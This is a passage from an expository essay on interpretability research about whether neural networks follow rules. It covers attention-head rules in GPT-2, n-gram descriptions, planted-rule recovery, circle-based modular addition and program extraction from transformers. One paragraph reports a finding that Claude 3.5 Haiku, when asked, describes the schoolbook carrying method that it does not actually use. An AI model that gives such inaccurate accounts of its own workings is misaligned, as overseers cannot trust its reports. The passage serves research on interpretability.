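We calculate how active the output feature is by adding up the value scores of the features at each position, each multiplied by the feature's activation and by the attention that the position receives. That attention depends on the sum of the attention scores for all pairs of active features. This is the head's computation written in terms of features, except that it omits the part of each vector that the SAE fails to capture.

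The rules come from picking out the pairs that matter most. In the paper's example, the current token is "speaks" and an earlier one is a Canadian city. If this pair has a high attention score, and "Canadian city" has a positive value score for a feature that promotes the word "English", the head follows a *skip-gram rule*:

[Canadian city] … speaks → English.

The dots mean that any number of words can come in between. Montreal is mostly French-speaking, so the head might also have an *absence rule*, which suppresses the same output:

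[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English.

A made-up example shows how the two interact. Suppose "Vancouver" has a score of 2 with "speaks" and a value of 1, while five other tokens have scores and values of 0. The attention on "Vancouver" is e² / (e² + 5) = 0.60, so the output is 0.60. If we add "Montreal", with a score of 4 and a value of −0.5, it gets 82% of the attention and "Vancouver" gets 11%. The output becomes 0.11 − 0.41 = −0.30, and the output feature switches off. Even if "Montreal" had a value of 0, the output would drop to 0.11, because the attention weights always add up to 1.

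This kind of competition can also produce a *counting rule*. If two kinds of word draw equal attention but have values of 1 and −1, the output feature is active only when words of the first kind outnumber words of the second. Other counting rules are met when one particular word occurs often enough.

No list of skip-gram rules can express an exception or a comparison of counts. Adding words to the earlier text can make more skip-grams match but never fewer, so added words can never switch the predicted feature off.

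### The test on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained a separate SAE on each attention head's output and sampled 100 output features per head. Their SAE for the inputs had 24,576 features, so there were about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, they kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by their scores alone or by estimating from sample texts how much the output feature depended on each pair. With the estimates, they needed fewer pairs to catch most of the cases where the output feature was active, but they also got more false alarms.

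The finished description predicts that the output feature is active if at least one of the chosen pairs is present, so it is a DNF in which each alternative has two conditions. In the first layer, input features correspond to particular tokens, so the rules are about words. One feature's strongest examples all fit the single rule "If … then", as in "If that's his attitude, then". Another feature, active in texts about cars, needs a longer list that pairs words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with words such as "sober" and "cruise".

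For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 texts with the strongest activations and 100 random texts with zero activation, and used half for evaluation. (Their appendix instead gives 150 of each, divided into three parts.) They found that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still scored worse.

A hundred short rules may be manageable for one feature, but each of the 144 heads has an SAE with 2,048 output features. At a hundred rules per feature, a full description of the attention heads would have about 29 million rules.

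The test is also easier than it sounds. It leaves out weak activations, which would show where a feature's boundary lies. It also contains few near misses, because a random text is unlikely to resemble the ones that activate the feature. As Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, this favours rules that are too broad. Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts also makes false alarms look rarer. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions in ordinary text, and its rules fire at 90% of those positions and wrongly at 10% of the others. Then 90% of the rules' predictions that the feature is active would be right in a balanced test, but only about 8% would be right in ordinary text.

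The rules leave out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each of GPT-2's layers. This doesn't matter in the first layer, because the head's inputs are tokens. In later layers, the inputs are features computed by earlier layers. To express a later layer's rule in words, we would have to replace each of these features with its own rules, as McCulloch and Pitts did with the formulas for their neurons. Friedman and colleagues suggest doing this while ignoring the feed-forward layers, and accept that the result would be approximate and incomplete.

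### How common are absence rules?

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, an input feature that draws more attention than the pair's input feature and has a negative value score. The paper gives three different accounts of how common distractors are. Absence rules appear in over a fourth of first-layer features according to the abstract and over a third according to the introduction, while the results section reports a distractor for most skip-gram features.

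The appendix partly reconciles these figures. It plots the share for each layer and describes absence rules as more common in higher layers, so they can be a minority in the first layer and a majority overall. It doesn't explain the difference between a fourth and a third, but it defines the strongest pair slightly differently from the main text, which could change the count.

A distractor in the weights affects the output only if it appears in the text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor, and these examples had lower activations on average. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added the distractor to the beginning of texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. Absence rules therefore do affect activations, but a description without them could still be accurate for most ordinary text.

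One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" appears in the text. The feature's value score is −0.007 for "twitter" and 0.119 for "://". Almost all of the suppression therefore comes from "twitter" drawing attention away, as "Montreal" would with a value of 0.

### Why examples are not enough

Researchers usually find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) automated this for features in GPT-2 small and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model each feature's top ten examples and had it write a description in a structured language, such as one for a political title followed by a last name. These descriptions scored about as well as ordinary English ones and were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared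 with 55 and 139 for two other methods.

But this approach would probably miss the exception in the web address feature. The top ten examples would all be web addresses without "twitter" in them, and a reader would have no reason to notice that the word was missing. The structured language couldn't express the exception anyway. It can specify words, categories, contexts, sequences, alternatives and optional parts, but not "unless". The usual scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they compare activating texts with random ones, and few random texts contain a Twitter address.

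Counting rules are hard to spot for a similar reason. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times. The texts that activate it most all repeat the word, so a reader might conclude that the feature detects "games" and expect it to respond just as much to a single mention. Finding the rule requires texts where the word occurs only once or twice, which are not among the top examples. The weights help by showing which words to test.

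### Attention in a larger model

Two studies from Anthropic applied the same kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from 2024. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits attention scores on individual prompts into contributions from pairs of features. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model correctly continues with "Sue". At least two pairs of features independently direct its attention to the earlier "Sue". One pair links "Mary" to the token that followed "Mary" earlier in the text, and the other links names of aunts and uncles to each other. The model also attends to names in general. A rule with a single pair, like those for GPT-2 small, would leave out much of this.

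Explaining a model's behavior on one prompt also does not establish a rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines an attention head that does three unrelated jobs, one of which concerns years. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs in individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, they found strong attention only up to 1986, so the simple rule fails for the remaining 13 years. They could not have discovered this limit from the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

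Another head in the same model seems to attend to the odd one out. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many ordinary texts that strongly activate the head don't clearly fit this rule. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The researchers found that an earlier head had put information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch, but a rule about the words alone could not have shown this.

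Absence rules are still hard to find in a model of this size. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify important inhibitory effects, and Luger and colleagues note that they cannot detect logic that depends on competition between tokens. It is also unclear whether SAE features are suited to expressing rules about attention. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that features learned from query and key vectors were no more useful than random vectors for explaining an important attention link.

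### Matching the next word with n-grams

We can avoid the problem of choosing features by treating the model as a black box. Timothy Nguyen, in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), compared a transformer's predictions with simple statistics of its training text. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens. Each of Nguyen's rules turns the last few tokens into a pattern by keeping some, dropping others and replacing others with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule looks up "the tired dog" in the training text, another looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any word, then "dog". The rule's prediction for the next token *t* is

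(number of times the pattern is followed by *t*) / (number of times the pattern is followed by anything).

There are 378 such rules with patterns of up to seven tokens. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token. The table compares the results with those of a single "back-off" rule, which always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text.

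| Training text | Transformer's parameters | Best of 378 rules | Back-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple children's stories) | 160 million | 79% | 57% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 billion | 68% | 44% |

The rules sometimes match the transformer's mistakes too. In one story, a character "loved to climb", but both the transformer and the best rule predicted "play" after "loved to".

Nguyen had to see the transformer's output before choosing the rule, so the 79% is not the fidelity of a rule list that could replace the transformer. The back-off rule can be applied without seeing that output, so its 57% is closer to what we have been calling fidelity. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. An explanation would also require knowing in advance which rule applies.

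Some agreement is to be expected with so many rules to choose from. If a set had one rule for every possible word, and each rule always predicted its own word, every top choice would match one of the rules. Nguyen therefore also compared the full probability distributions, using a distance that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the longer patterns do capture something about the transformer's predictions, though they leave much unexplained.

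Nguyen found that the rules' agreement with the transformers changed little as the transformers grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. However, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation between a model's predictions and those of a fixed 5-gram model falls from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The fixed model may be the better guide here, because it stays the same for every prediction. Nguyen considered it clear that the best language models of 2024 went well beyond n-gram rules, for example when writing a long rhyming poem about mathematics.

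### Planting a rule and looking for it

Usually nobody knows which rules a language model's behaviour fits, so it is hard to tell whether an extraction method has missed any. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) therefore planted known rules and tried to recover them from the model's answers.

Sovrano asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, to explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, such as how common it is and how positively people write about it. Sovrano then measured properties of the explanations, including their length, readability and subjectivity. This turned a problem about text into one about tables of numbers, which standard rule extraction methods can handle. There were three sets of planted rules:

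- **One condition:** If the topic's commonness is 4 or less, answer in one sentence; otherwise, write several paragraphs.
- **Two conditions:** If commonness is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, write several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, also write in a subjective, negative way.
- **A condition with gaps:** Do the same as in the second set, but also use convoluted language if the topic's interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5.

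Each set affects several properties of the answers, which gives 14 combinations of a condition and an affected property, or 70 across the five models. Sovrano compared two existing methods with a new one, RuleSHAP, which first uses a standard technique called SHAP to estimate how much each scale matters overall. It then builds many small decision trees, favouring the important scales, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule, and keeps and ranks the most useful ones. RuleFit, an older method, works similarly but without the SHAP estimates.

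The table shows how often the top-ranked rule was exactly right, with the correct scales, thresholds and affected property.

| Planted rules | Cases | Single decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Two conditions | 25 | 0% | 32% | 72% |
| With gaps | 30 | 0% | 27% | 40% |
| All | 70 | 0% | 31% | 57% |

RuleSHAP recovers rules with two conditions as well as rules with one, but recovery drops sharply for the rules with gaps. The 40% for the third set also counts the length rule from the second set, so it does not measure only conditions with gaps. Recovery also varied by model, from 11 of the 14 combinations for GPT-4o to only five for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

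Most of the failures were near misses, with one wrong scale or threshold. Sovrano also scored how well each method's top-ranked rule picked out the topics that met the planted condition, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The median score was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, so the two methods identified the affected topics about equally well, although RuleSHAP found the exact rule nearly twice as often. As with Quine's two grammars, different rules can fit almost the same behaviour.

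Finding an unknown rule would be harder than this test suggests. RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and only the ranking indicates which ones to take seriously. The planted conditions also used three of RuleSHAP's 11 scales, so its rules could express them. If a model behaved differently whenever a prompt contained a particular word, these scales might not reveal it, even in combination.

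A separate program, not the language model, checked the planted conditions. It looked up each topic's ratings and added the instruction to the prompt only if the condition held. The model only had to follow an instruction such as "write one sentence". The test is therefore a good check of the extraction method, but it can't show whether a language model's own weights contain rules of this form.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planted rules. GPT-4o, for example, tended to write longer and more readable explanations of common topics. For Llama-3.1 8B, the extracted rules predicted the direction of an effect correctly for 97% of new topics on average. This shows the patterns are stable, though predicting whether an answer will be longer is much easier than predicting its length. Sovrano treats such rules as hypotheses for an auditor to test, not as causal mechanisms.

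A later method does connect rules to causes inside the model, with mixed results. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) looked for rules that predict when neutralising a single internal activation changes whether the model gets an arithmetic answer right. They found good rules for 114 of 135 influential activations in Qwen2-7B, but for only 12 of 40 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

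## Does a trained network run one algorithm or many partial rules?

Arithmetic is useful for studying how a network gets its answers because the correct rule is well known. A network that adds correctly might use one general procedure or combine many partial rules that each cover some cases. There is strong evidence that very small networks that learned a single kind of sum use one general procedure. Researchers have found signs of both in language models.

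### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the transformer trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but failed on most of the others. It got nearly all the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

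They studied the weights and found that the transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Adding 7 and 8 on a clock face works the same way. The numbers are 30° apart, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. This matches the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

The transformer stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions with the formulas

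cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*,

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

For 7 and 8, the first formula gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These values put the point at 90°, which is the correct angle.

To choose an answer, the transformer scores every candidate by cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the candidate's angle. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less. But with 113 numbers on the circle, the next number still scores 0.998, so a slight error could change the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the transformer avoids this by using several circles. On circle *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a turn from the one before. The transformer mainly used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right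 answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

### The evidence for the algorithm

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the transformer's scores. This shows only a good fit, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%.

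They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. When they replaced these units' activity with the formula, accuracy did not change. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on other small models, in which five frequencies were enough to preserve the models' solutions and necessary for their performance.

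This evidence is much stronger than fidelity because it ties each step of the description to something inside the network. It also shows that whether a network runs one algorithm or many partial rules can change during training. The transformer memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The rotation then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, training, which penalised large weights, removed most of what remained of those answers. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a general algorithm and something like a lookup table. Accuracy on the training pairs was perfect throughout this period, so it did not reveal the change.

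### A second way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. They compared two one-layer transformers that learned to add two numbers modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer added their angles, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. The other averaged the two points, giving a point inside the circle, which the paper calls the Pizza algorithm.

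It works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The table shows this for a 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 30°, 60° | 90° | 45° | 0.97 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 210°, 240° | 90° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 150°, 300° | 90° | 225° | 0.26 |
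| 1 and 7 | 8 | 30°, 210° | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 60°, 240° | 300° | none | 0 |

The directions 45° and 225° are the two ends of the same line, so a network that finds the line has found the sum. Pairs on opposite sides of the circle are a problem because their midpoint is always the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look identical even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Several circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

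Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes easy. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute. The score of the right answer should also depend on how far apart the two numbers are in the Pizza algorithm, but not in the Clock algorithm. The network with fixed attention showed this dependence. When the network's numbers were reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

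Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used no circles. The rule "add and keep the remainder" fits every network here that adds correctly, so we can't use it to work out which procedure a given network uses.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results.

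A prime number such as 59 can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a set of numbers close together on one of the circles, and the answer is the number that the sets for different circles have in common. They tested the proposal on transformers with both kinds of attention and on ordinary feedforward networks, with one to four layers. In most settings, they could replace the units' activity with idealised waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

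They also proved that a network of this type needs few circles. According to their formula, if four circles are chosen at random for addition modulo 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer will outscore every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 113² = 12,769, eight circles are enough.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated all the neurons that share a representation as one group. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm and to representations of equivalent shape.

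How far this contradicts Zhong and colleagues depends on how much detail we include in the word "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order, although one keeps its notes in a list and the other in a queue. For many purposes those are the same algorithm. But if we want to predict which sums will fail when someone removes a circle, we need to know whether the network averages points or adds angles. I therefore think that the more abstract account is a useful addition to the detailed ones but can't replace them. (Researchers have disagreed in a similar way about networks that learned to combine permutations.)

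The coordinates we choose can also make an algorithm hard to see. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime do so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, we can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. The networks had seemed to use a much messier method, with every frequency at once, because researchers had analysed multiplication with a tool suited to addition. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain.

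### Is a rotation a rule?

The transformer's behaviour fits a rule, even though a rotation doesn't look much like a list of conditions. The rule "the answer is the remainder of *a* + *b*" covers every input, and we could check it on all 12,769 pairs. Without variables, we would need 12,769 separate rules, such as "if *a* is 7 and *b* is 8, the answer is 15". Changing either number always changes the answer, so each condition has to name both numbers exactly.

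Pinker and Prince complained that the past-tense network of 1986 had no variable. The rotation comes close to one, because the same operation handles every pair, but it works only for the 113 numbers whose positions the transformer learned during training. A person who knows the rule can apply it to 200 + 300, but the transformer has no input for 200.

The transformer's intermediate steps are continuous and slightly inaccurate, but it outputs whichever of the 113 possible answers scores highest, so small errors in the angles don't change the answer. The parity network that tracked odd and even with a single number was reliable for much the same reason. In Aizawa's terms, the rotation is a governing rule that is not explicit, because it causes the answers but is not stated anywhere in the transformer.

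### Many narrow conditions in language models

Language models learn to add as a side effect of learning to predict text, and they see some sums far more often than others. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that such models use neither the schoolbook method nor any other general procedure. They traced much of the models' success at arithmetic to a small share of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each of these neurons responds to a particular pattern, such as a number ending in 0 or a result in a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of partial rules a "bag of heuristics".

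A made-up example shows how such neurons could add 36 and 59. Each neuron adds one point to every answer it favours:

| Condition | Answers it favours | 85 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number is in the 30s and the other in the 50s | 80 to 98 | +1 | +1 | +1 | |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Those ending in 5 | +1 | | +1 | +1 |
| Both numbers are above 35 and their sum is near 100 | 90 to 110 | | +1 | +1 | +1 |
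| **Total** | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Together, the neurons make 95 the model's answer, though none determines it alone. Their conditions are closer to the soft constraints that Smolensky described than to strict rules, because a neuron can respond even when the model gives an answer that the neuron does not promote. A model that works this way can be accurate on common sums but fail on sums that too few neurons cover.

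### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a spring-shaped curve. The helix combines a quantity that grows steadily with the number and circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

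In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, this nine-parameter helix fitted the model's internal state better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark took this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

The evidence is stronger for the helix than for the algorithm. If a model represents numbers as points on a helix, we would expect it to represent the answer that way too, whatever method it used. A collection of narrow heuristics could also end with the point for 95. To show that the model adds angles, researchers need evidence about the intermediate steps, like that which Nanda and colleagues obtained by substituting formulas for individual units.

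*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds evidence that at least one model has a general mechanism for addition. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. The model adds the numbers in base 10 and then converts the result, rather than using a circle of 12 for months and another of 7 for days. For example, five months after October becomes 10 + 5 = 15, and then March. The study isolated 28 neurons that contribute to the circles used in the addition. The same mechanism serves all three subjects, which would be surprising if the model had only learned separate facts about each. But the study covers only one model, and the questions all involve addition.

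### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic's 2025 account of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One path estimates the size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly. Neither path can determine the sum alone, but the two can together. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

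The method needs no carrying, but it is hard to tell apart from the schoolbook method by its mistakes. When the correct sum is 95, a person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so does a model whose estimate is ten too low but whose last digit is right.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to do addition by other means during training. The model can therefore state a rule correctly without being guided by it in Quine's sense, so a model's account of its method is poor evidence of which rule it follows.

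This may be different when a model writes out its reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines written reasoning in which a model computes a carry in one passage and uses it in a later one. If the later passage actually depends on the earlier one, the text is part of the procedure, much as the tape is for a Turing machine. The paper also cites findings that many words in such reasoning are unnecessary for the final answer, though this is less true of difficult problems.

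### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look at neurons individually or in groups. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of ten, and is active only near its peak, responds to numbers with certain last digits, so on its own it looks like a narrow heuristic. But the small networks that add by rotation are made of such neurons, each active for only some of the sums. Finding neurons that respond under narrow conditions therefore doesn't rule out a general algorithm.

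The two paths in Claude also resemble parts of the helix. The circle that repeats every ten numbers represents the last digit, and the steadily growing quantity represents the approximate size. Descriptions in terms of paths and of circles could both be true of the same model.

One real difference is that an algorithm for addition should keep working when the numbers get larger, at least for a while, whereas a set of heuristics might not. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the Clock algorithm to GPT-J, among other models, based on numbers below 100. In a test by Sovrano and colleagues with numbers up to 299, GPT-J solved only 2% of the problems. About a quarter of the problems were additions, so it got at most about 8% of the additions right. The prompts and the scoring may explain some of the difference, but we would expect a model with a robust general method to do better.

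Carrying is another point of conflict. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues that because the carry is an essential part of addition, the mechanisms found so far may not be unique or even faithful to what models do. This seems too strong for small numbers, because neither the two paths nor the circles need a separate carry. The objection is more convincing for long numbers. With ten digits, neighbouring numbers on a circle covering the whole range would be 360°/10¹⁰ apart, far too close for a noisy network to distinguish. A model that writes its answer one piece at a time also has to determine whether the digits still to come will produce a carry.

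*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looked for this information in models' internal activity using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from that activity. It also attributed wrong digits to wrong carries, but it inferred the carry errors from the digits themselves, after checking that models generally add individual digits correctly. For example, it counted a digit that was one too low as a missed carry. The study treated the build-up towards a carry as a continuous quantity, whereas the schoolbook carry is either 0 or 1. A successful probe shows that information about carries is present, but further interventions are needed to show that the model uses it.

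### Rules for single neurons

Sovrano and colleagues made the idea of partial rules more precise by finding out when each neuron matters. A "neuron" here is a single number in the output of a feed-forward layer. For each influential neuron, they set its value to its average while the model wrote its answer, and recorded which answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their rules predict these changes from properties such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200", many of which were proposed by a language model.

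Across three models and two tasks, they found 1,749 influential neurons. For 399 of them, or 23%, the extracted rule predicted the changes well on held-out cases, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The success rate was higher for arithmetic, at 241 of 485 neurons:

| Model | Problems solved | Influential neurons | Good rule, held-out cases | Good rule, all cases |
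|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

For Qwen2-7B, far fewer rules passed in the last column, even though the method chose and scored each rule on the same cases there, which should make passing easier. The figure of 114 may therefore depend partly on which cases were held out.

The method begins with rules that predict which problems the model solves, and uses them to decide where to look for neurons. When Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the outcomes before extracting these starting rules, as a control, the number of neurons with good rules fell from 399 to 124. But it was 342 when they used no starting rules and grouped problems by the model's internal activity instead. The good rules for neurons therefore seem to reflect something in the models, but starting from rules helps only modestly.

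The results give mixed support to the heuristics account. Many neurons matter under conditions that a short rule can describe. But neutralising one neuron in an early layer of Qwen2-7B made at least 97% of previously correct answers wrong. That neuron probably supports something nearly all the calculations need, rather than being one narrow heuristic among many. Of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects in that model, 42 were in two early layers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had emphasised late ones. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that late neurons are close to the answer and influence it directly, while the model needs early ones to reach that stage.

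Neutralising a neuron could also correct a wrong answer. For 72.8% of the problems that Qwen2-7B got wrong, at least one influential neuron had this effect. We would expect this if neurons sometimes add enough support for a wrong answer to change the output. With 135 neurons to try on each problem, though, some near misses may have been corrected by chance.

These rules describe when the model depends on a neuron, but not what the neuron computes. Sovrano and colleagues call a good rule evidence of an interpretable trigger, not proof that the mechanism is symbolic.

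### Which transformers become short programs?

Huang and colleagues looked for whole algorithms instead, by rewriting small transformers as programs and then pruning the lines that make little difference. Before pruning, a program does exactly what its transformer does, if all the transformer's normalising steps can be treated as linear. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program, which works out each character's share of the string and picks the largest.

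Another transformer had learned to sort numbers. Its program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the current one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it starts with 4, then finds 9, 10 and 15 in turn. Each line of the program comes from the transformer's weights, so there is much better reason to think it describes the mechanism than there would be for a program that only gives the same outputs.

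Huang and colleagues trained the transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. They counted a program as successful if it matched the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Tasks | Some transformer also worked on longer inputs | Program found for these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (sorting, copying, counting and so on) | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

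The other six tasks include parity, copying strings with repeated symbols, and adding binary numbers. On these six, no transformer worked on longer inputs and the method found no program. The failure on addition is weak evidence about networks that can add, because the transformer trained to add got only half of the short sums right.

Huang and colleagues ran a more telling test on six transformers that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but failed on long ones. The transformers might have followed a simple program on short inputs that the method missed only because they behaved erratically on long ones, so the researchers repeated the search using short inputs alone. It succeeded for three of the six. The other three seem to get their nearly perfect scores from something more complicated, though a short program of another kind might still exist. The method also failed on five languages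 whose transformers did work on longer inputs, so a failure doesn't prove that a transformer has no simple algorithm.

A successful search may find only one of several algorithms for a task. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers of the same design from different random starting points. When the task was to find the most frequent character, all ten yielded the same program. When it was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, seven of the ten yielded programs, four of which were distinct.

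They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, because its training text is so varied, but parts of the model might have one. Their program for copying strings without repeated symbols finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs whatever followed it. Language models contain attention heads that do the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku relies partly on this pattern when it completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue".

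## What would show that a network uses the rule extracted from it?

Huang and colleagues took every line of their programs from a transformer's weights, so each line already had a counterpart in the network. With most extracted rules, someone has to match the steps to parts of the network afterwards. Philosophers found in the 1980s that this kind of matching, if it is inventive enough, can make almost any object appear to run almost any program.

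### Rocks and walls

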